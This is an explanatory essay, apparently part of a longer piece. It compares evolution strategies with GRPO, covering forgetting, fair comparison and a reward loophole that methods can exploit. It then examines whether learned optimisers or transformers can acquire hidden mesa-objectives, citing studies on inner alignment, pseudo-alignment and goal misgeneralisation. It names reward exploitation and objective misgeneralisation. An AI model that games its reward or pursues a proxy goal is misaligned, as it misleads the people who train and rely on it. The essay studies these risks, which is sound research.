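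GRPO had a small KL penalty in that experiment and ES had none, which could have favoured GRPO. But Hoy and colleagues found a similar pattern without the penalty. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ES lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. The cumulative ES losses after each task were 0.5, 1.3, 2.9 and 3.7 points. Accumulating noise would produce roughly this steady growth, although the changes of task may also have contributed. ES did not lower scores on every test. On a test of following instructions, it gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

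In a single-run repeat with Llama 3.2 3B, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% just after ES training on that task to 20.3% after training on the other three tasks. With GRPO, it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

GRPO's advantage seems to come from changing the model less. When Hoy and colleagues pushed a trained model further along each method's direction of change, the GRPO direction damaged general abilities more than the ES direction did over the same distance. The ES direction did about as much harm as a random one.

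*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* argues that large movement does not have to cause forgetting. Its ES models moved 41 to 44 times as far as its GRPO models but mostly kept their performance on tasks outside training. On the five benchmarks other than school mathematics, average accuracy on a single try fell by about half a point for Qwen 2.5 7B and rose by about 1.5 points for Llama 3.2 3B. The paper attributes the earlier forgetting result to overfitting on a small training set, and notes that the result came from one model, one training task and one test.

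Overfitting is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hoy and colleagues also trained on 200 examples per task and saw no overfitting on the tasks themselves, yet MMLU accuracy fell. Training length probably matters too, since 300 ES updates per task reduced performance on earlier tasks much more than 100 did.

Engineers can therefore limit the damage by stopping training earlier. By the random-walk formula, using four times as many copies would also halve the distance, but each update would take four times the computation. Engineers can also undo the smallest parameter changes after training. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* reports that resetting 78% to 93% of the changed parameters shortened the total distance by 14% to 39% and hardly affected accuracy on the trained task. These results don't show whether resetting would also restore lost abilities.

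### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

GRPO uses more computation per response than ES because it also has to backpropagate. If 32 ES copies take as much computation as eight GRPO responses, then the conciseness experiment, which used 30 of each, gave GRPO about four times as much computation per update. The extra computation makes the ES result more impressive, but it also gave GRPO more opportunity to find the exploit.

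Tuning can affect scores more than the choice of method does. On Countdown with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Qiu and colleagues got 37.3% with ES. Their best reinforcement learning result for that model was 14.8% in the 2025 version of their paper and 31.0% in the 2026 version, which the earlier table uses. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* reports 53.0% with ES and 56.4% with GRPO for the same model and type of puzzle. These scores are higher partly because the prompt format was different. In a fair test, each method would get the same prompts and the same number of tuning runs, and researchers would choose the settings without looking at how much each method exploits the reward.

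Matching ES and GRPO by distance in parameter space would make little sense, because GRPO's accuracy falls quickly when its parameter changes are scaled up even moderately. Changes in the model's outputs are easier to compare, but researchers have to measure them on unrelated tasks as well. After Hoy and colleagues trained models on Countdown, the ES model had a lower KL divergence on that task than the GRPO model (0.21 against 0.38), although its parameters had moved 87 times as far. Over the whole sequence of tasks, ES changed outputs on the other tasks about 53% as much as on the task in training, compared with 23% for GRPO, though the ES figure varied a lot between runs. Qiu and colleagues report a low KL for ES, but they measured it on eight short questions much like the training ones, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour.

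Both methods would also need to be trained on the same reward, with an exploit that scores higher than any honest answer and a separate measure of true performance. The loophole that Deng and colleagues used would be a good starting point. Researchers could run ES and GRPO on it many times and compare their true performance at the same reward level, so that a method doesn't look safer just because it learns more slowly.

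## Can a learned optimiser acquire an objective of its own?

A learned optimiser could in principle acquire an objective that differs from the one its outer loop scores, but there is no good evidence that any existing one has. When researchers analysed small learned optimisers, they mostly found familiar techniques such as momentum. Larger learned optimisers have more memory and more information about the training run, and researchers understand them less well. Transformers trained on regression problems can learn a simple internal optimiser, but researchers disagree about whether large language models do the same.

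### Training selects behaviour

The argument for concern comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system. The definition depends on what happens inside the system, so a bottle cap is not an optimiser. It keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching, not the cap.

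Training is an optimiser in this sense because it searches through possible parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser, and they call the score that programmers write for it the base objective. If the resulting model also searches, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective of its search, which nobody writes, is the mesa-objective.

If θ stands for the model's parameters and π for its behaviour, training looks for

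θ* = argmax_θ O_base(π_θ), where π_θ = argmax_π O_mesa(π; θ)

The mesa-objective affects the base score only through the behaviour it produces, so training cannot select between two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour on the training tasks. If pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, a system that maximises button presses and one that maximises light will both press the button as often as they can. If the lamp later gets a separate switch, the two systems may behave differently.

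A mesa-optimiser is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Preventing this is the problem of inner alignment. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the designers intended.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate pseudo-alignment with cleaning robots. One robot maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well in training, but later it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. Another tries to minimise the amount of stuff in existence and mistakenly believes that the dirt it collects is destroyed. It cleans well at first, but its behaviour gets worse once it learns that the dirt still exists.

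### When would training produce a searcher?

Hubinger and colleagues expect varied tasks to favour internal search, because a system that searches can work out what to do in each new situation. They give a simple model. Training has a fixed budget P of optimisation effort and must prepare a system for N situations that each need a different policy. Giving the system the ability to do x units of searching for itself costs f(x) of the budget, and training divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then receives

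(P − f(x))/N + x

For example, let P = 100 and f(x) = x². The best x is 1 with two situations, 5 with ten, and 10 with twenty or more. At x = 10, the whole budget goes to building the ability to search.

They argue that search also becomes more likely if the model is large, has a memory and was trained by a process that favours short descriptions, since a search procedure can be a compact substitute for a long list of responses. But training improves a model in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of its parts are in place. A penalty on computing time also makes search less likely. If a mesa-optimiser arises anyway, the same penalty could favour a proxy over the true objective, because the proxy takes less computation to pursue.

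These arguments are theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues say the conditions for mesa-optimisation are very poorly understood.

### Inside a small learned rule

Hubinger and colleagues set aside systems that an outer loop deliberately trains to optimise, which include the learned optimisers discussed here. A learned optimiser does search through a model's parameters over many steps, but each new task supplies the objective through its own loss and gradients. To pursue a different objective by search, the optimiser would have to predict the effects of its updates and choose among them accordingly. A rule with 197 meta-parameters that takes in 39 numbers about one parameter has very little capacity or information for such predictions. It has no access to the training data and no information about the model's purpose.

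*Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020) analysed how four learned optimisers work. Each was a small recurrent network that received only gradients and was trained on one kind of task: linear regression, the Rosenbrock function (a curved two-parameter valley), a toy classification problem, or digit classification. Each beat momentum, RMSProp and Adam on average training loss, the score used in outer training, even though those three optimisers' settings had been chosen from 2,500 random samples per task.

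They first held a rule's memory fixed and plotted its step against the gradient. For plain gradient descent, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Departures from that line reveal other techniques.

| Technique | Sign in the plot | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | The line shifts up or down | All four rules |
| Gradient clipping | The line flattens at large gradients | Clear on Rosenbrock, very slight on regression |
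| Learning-rate schedule | The slope changes over time, even with zero gradients | Regression and digits |
| Step-size adaptation | The slope varies with the rule's memory | All four rules |

They then studied how the memory changes. With the gradient set to zero, they searched for fixed points, memory states that stay as they are. Close to a fixed point the rule is almost linear, and its memory splits into separate components that each follow

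v ← βv + αg + constant

Apart from the constant, this is the formula for momentum. The number β determines how long past gradients matter. At β = 0.9, the influence of a gradient falls by a tenth at every step.

For one linear regression rule, running a single component alone reproduced the full rule's behaviour almost exactly. That component's α and β matched the best settings for hand-written momentum. With more outer training, the rule did better than momentum.

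The schedules are more surprising, because these rules receive no step count. Their memory drifts towards a fixed point even when all the gradients are zero, and the slope rises and then falls along the way. Three of the rules also adapt their step size with an effect similar to that of RMSProp, but through a different mechanism. RMSProp is a hand-written method that, like Adam, divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. In the three learned rules, a series of large gradients moves the memory into a region where the slope is shallower.

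Some behaviour remains unexplained. In the digit rule, the step gets smaller again once the gradient is large enough. This happened with several random seeds, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not know what purpose it serves, if any. The same rule used lower learning rates for biases than for weights, but they warn that the rule may be responding to something else that differs between the two. They also have no overall explanation of how the mechanisms work together.

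Still, none of the mechanisms they identified involves planning or a second objective. This is fairly strong evidence that small rules with one practice task and one input have neither, but much weaker evidence about rules like VeLO. *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata, 2023) described the inner workings of learned optimisers as still not fully understood.

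### Larger rules and a preference for small weights

Newer rules meet more of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues list. The optimiser in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2020) has a similar design to the later VeLO, with an LSTM for every tensor. Its inputs include both training and validation loss, and its outer training used about 6,000 tasks.

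Metz and colleagues tested the 2020 rule on the loss ½(x − y)², which is zero along the line x = y. From (3, 1), gradient descent goes to the nearest solution, (2, 2). The learned rule moved towards the line but also drifted towards (0, 0), as if the loss included a penalty on large parameters. The gradient is zero on the line, so the drift must depend on other inputs, such as the current values of the parameters.

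The preference for small weights is the closest thing to a separate objective that anyone has observed in these learned rules, since the training loss alone does not determine the final weights. It probably arose because the outer loop scored the rule on validation loss, and keeping weights small often helps a model on new data. Ordinary weight decay has the same effect without any search. But the preference could still do harm on a task whose best solution has large weights.

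Metz and colleagues acknowledge they have no good way to tell what other preferences a learned optimiser has acquired. They mention the suggestion that learned optimisers could lead to advanced AI that does not do what its creators hoped, but see no immediate danger from their own work.

Two features of current designs make internal search less likely. The rule runs at every training step, so it must be fast to keep the speed advantage it was built for. Its memory also resets with each training run, so it cannot carry a plan from one run to the next.

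### Optimisers that train their successors

Learned optimisers can also train other learned optimisers. Metz and colleagues used their trained 2020 optimiser in place of Adam to train new optimisers from random starting points. Over 10,000 outer updates, it worked about as well as Adam with a tuned learning rate, although none of its practice tasks resembled this one. When they continued beyond 10,000 updates, which was about the length of its practice runs, the new optimisers got worse.

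In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) removed the hand-written optimiser. They started with ten randomly initialised optimisers and used them to train one another. About every three hours, a form of population-based training compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimiser that was training it. Half the time, it also replaced that training optimiser with another from the population.

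At first the rules diverged or learned slowly, because random rules were doing the training. After several days they matched Adam when it used one learning rate for all tasks, and they improved faster as the rules training them got better. They eventually beat Adam even when its learning rate was tuned for each task, at least on the kinds of task used in training. The experiment ran for ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores, using up to 120 million core-hours.

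If one rule trains another, its biases could affect its successor. A bias towards small weights, for example, might push the successor towards small meta-parameters. The comparison on 100 tasks would tend to remove biases that hurt performance on those tasks, but not ones that only matter elsewhere. The 2021 experiment measured only performance, so it does not show whether this happens. People still chose the tasks, the score and the selection procedure, so the feedback loop was a faster way to improve a score that people had written.

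### Do language models contain an optimiser?

In-context learning is a stronger candidate for mesa-optimisation. A language model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on such examples.

Suppose the prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the task is to predict y for a new input x. A linear model Wx that starts at W = 0 and takes one gradient step on the squared error, with learning rate η, predicts

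(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention layer computes the same kind of sum by comparing the new input with each earlier one and adding up the earlier values, weighted by similarity. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and η = 0.4, the gradient step gives W = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. The attention layer computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6. The two are equivalent only if the attention layer leaves out the softmax, which standard attention uses to turn similarities into weights that add up to one.

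Von Oswald and colleagues then trained such a layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of a gradient step, and so did its weights, after the researchers accounted for equivalent ways of scaling them. Transformers with several layers outperformed plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for curvature. The researchers call these transformers mesa-optimisers but expect the result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

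It is debatable whether the single layer is a mesa-optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The sum in the example is both a gradient step and an average of known answers weighted by similarity, and the layer never compares candidate solutions. Even if the layer qualifies, it shows no sign of a harmful objective. Its implied loss is the squared error on the examples, which is closely related to the squared error that training minimised.

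*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the hypothesis to next-token prediction. It proposes that training on this task also produces an internal optimiser, which fits a small model to each sequence as the tokens arrive.

Even for linear regression, researchers disagree about which algorithm trained transformers use. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a second-order method, which takes curvature into account, instead of gradient descent. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that a transformer needs particular parameter values to carry out such an algorithm, which training might not find.

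Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that these experiments are weak evidence about real language models. The small transformers were trained on the same kind of regression problem that the researchers later tested, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the construction of von Oswald and colleagues would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, and the real matrices are much less sparse. Another language model, GPT-J, kept roughly the same in-context ability during a period of training in which its weights changed steadily, so the ability does not depend on one particular setting of the weights.

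In-context learning also behaves differently from gradient descent on a whole batch, which gives the same result whatever the order of the examples. LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when Shen and colleagues rearranged eight examples in its prompt. This does not rule out methods that process examples one at a time. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes analyses of transformers in which each position can use only earlier ones. In these transformers, the construction becomes online gradient descent, which depends on the order of the examples and may never reach the best solution.

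Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning of the model or parts of it, and found that the two change the model's outputs differently. This counts against the claim that a prompt works like fine-tuning. A hidden optimiser could still be fitting some other internal model, but that is much harder to test.

Recent work has not settled the question. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax attention may learn to classify by a form of gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews the gradient-descent account alongside a rival account, in which the model averages over hypotheses that fit the prompt. A model that works this way need not be minimising anything. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) attributes in-context learning to more than one mechanism.

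### A definition based on reward

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, defines inner misalignment without requiring explicit search. In *What is inner alignment?*, he considers an agent trained on many reinforcement learning problems. Training uses reward to score the agent, but the agent receives only observations, and there is no reward after training. To do well, it has to learn which observations correspond to reward. It is misaligned if the reward function it has implicitly learned does not match the desired one on a new problem.

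For example, suppose each option produces two numbers, a and b, and the true reward is a. If a and b are always equal in training, an agent that has learned to maximise b gets a perfect score. If it later has to choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1.5), it picks the second option and gets no reward.

Learned optimisers are less exposed to this problem than Leike's agent, because a new task supplies gradients of its loss at every step. They become more exposed when the outer loop scores them on something whose gradient they don't receive during use. The 2020 rule received the value of the validation loss but not its gradient, so it needed built-in assumptions about which solutions would work on new data. A language model that has to infer a task's goal from a few examples is closer to Leike's case.

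Leike proposes retraining the system on the new problems, using a reward function that designers trust for those problems. The designers would also have to notice that the problems had changed and, in high-stakes settings, keep the system from doing damage before retraining. For a learned optimiser, this would mean more outer training on the new tasks, which is expensive if the models are large.

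### Wrong objective or failure to generalise?

Both definitions assume that a network has an identifiable objective. But any behaviour maximises some objective, even if that objective is just to behave in exactly that way. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about their bottle cap, and acknowledge that there is no general and precise definition of an optimiser. They assume that internal search leads to coherent goals, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. Attributing an objective to a network is therefore useful only if it predicts the network's behaviour in new situations better than a list of its usual behaviours does.

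In an experiment that Leike describes, Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It consistently went to the star. The agent had kept its skill at navigating but used it to reach the wrong target, whereas wandering around or getting stuck would have been a plain failure to generalise. This does not demonstrate internal search, because a simple habit of moving towards yellow would produce the same result.

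Most known failures of learned optimisers look like a loss of skill. For example, when a learned update rule diverges on a larger model, the run does not reach some other goal. Researchers would have evidence of a wrong objective if runs on unfamiliar tasks reliably ended with a low value of some other quantity, such as the size of the weights, while the loss stayed higher than necessary. The runs should also return to that result after researchers move the parameters away from it.

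Weight decay could pass both of these tests, so researchers would need a harder one to detect search. They could build tasks in which the weights have to grow before they can shrink further. A fixed pull towards zero would get stuck, whereas a rule that searched for small weights might let them grow first.

The most direct test would be to change the rule's internals, much as Maheswaranathan and colleagues isolated the component responsible for momentum. If part of the rule's memory represents a target, changing that part should make training runs head toward a different target without making the rule less capable. If the change only makes training worse, that part of the memory probably contributes to the rule's general skill.
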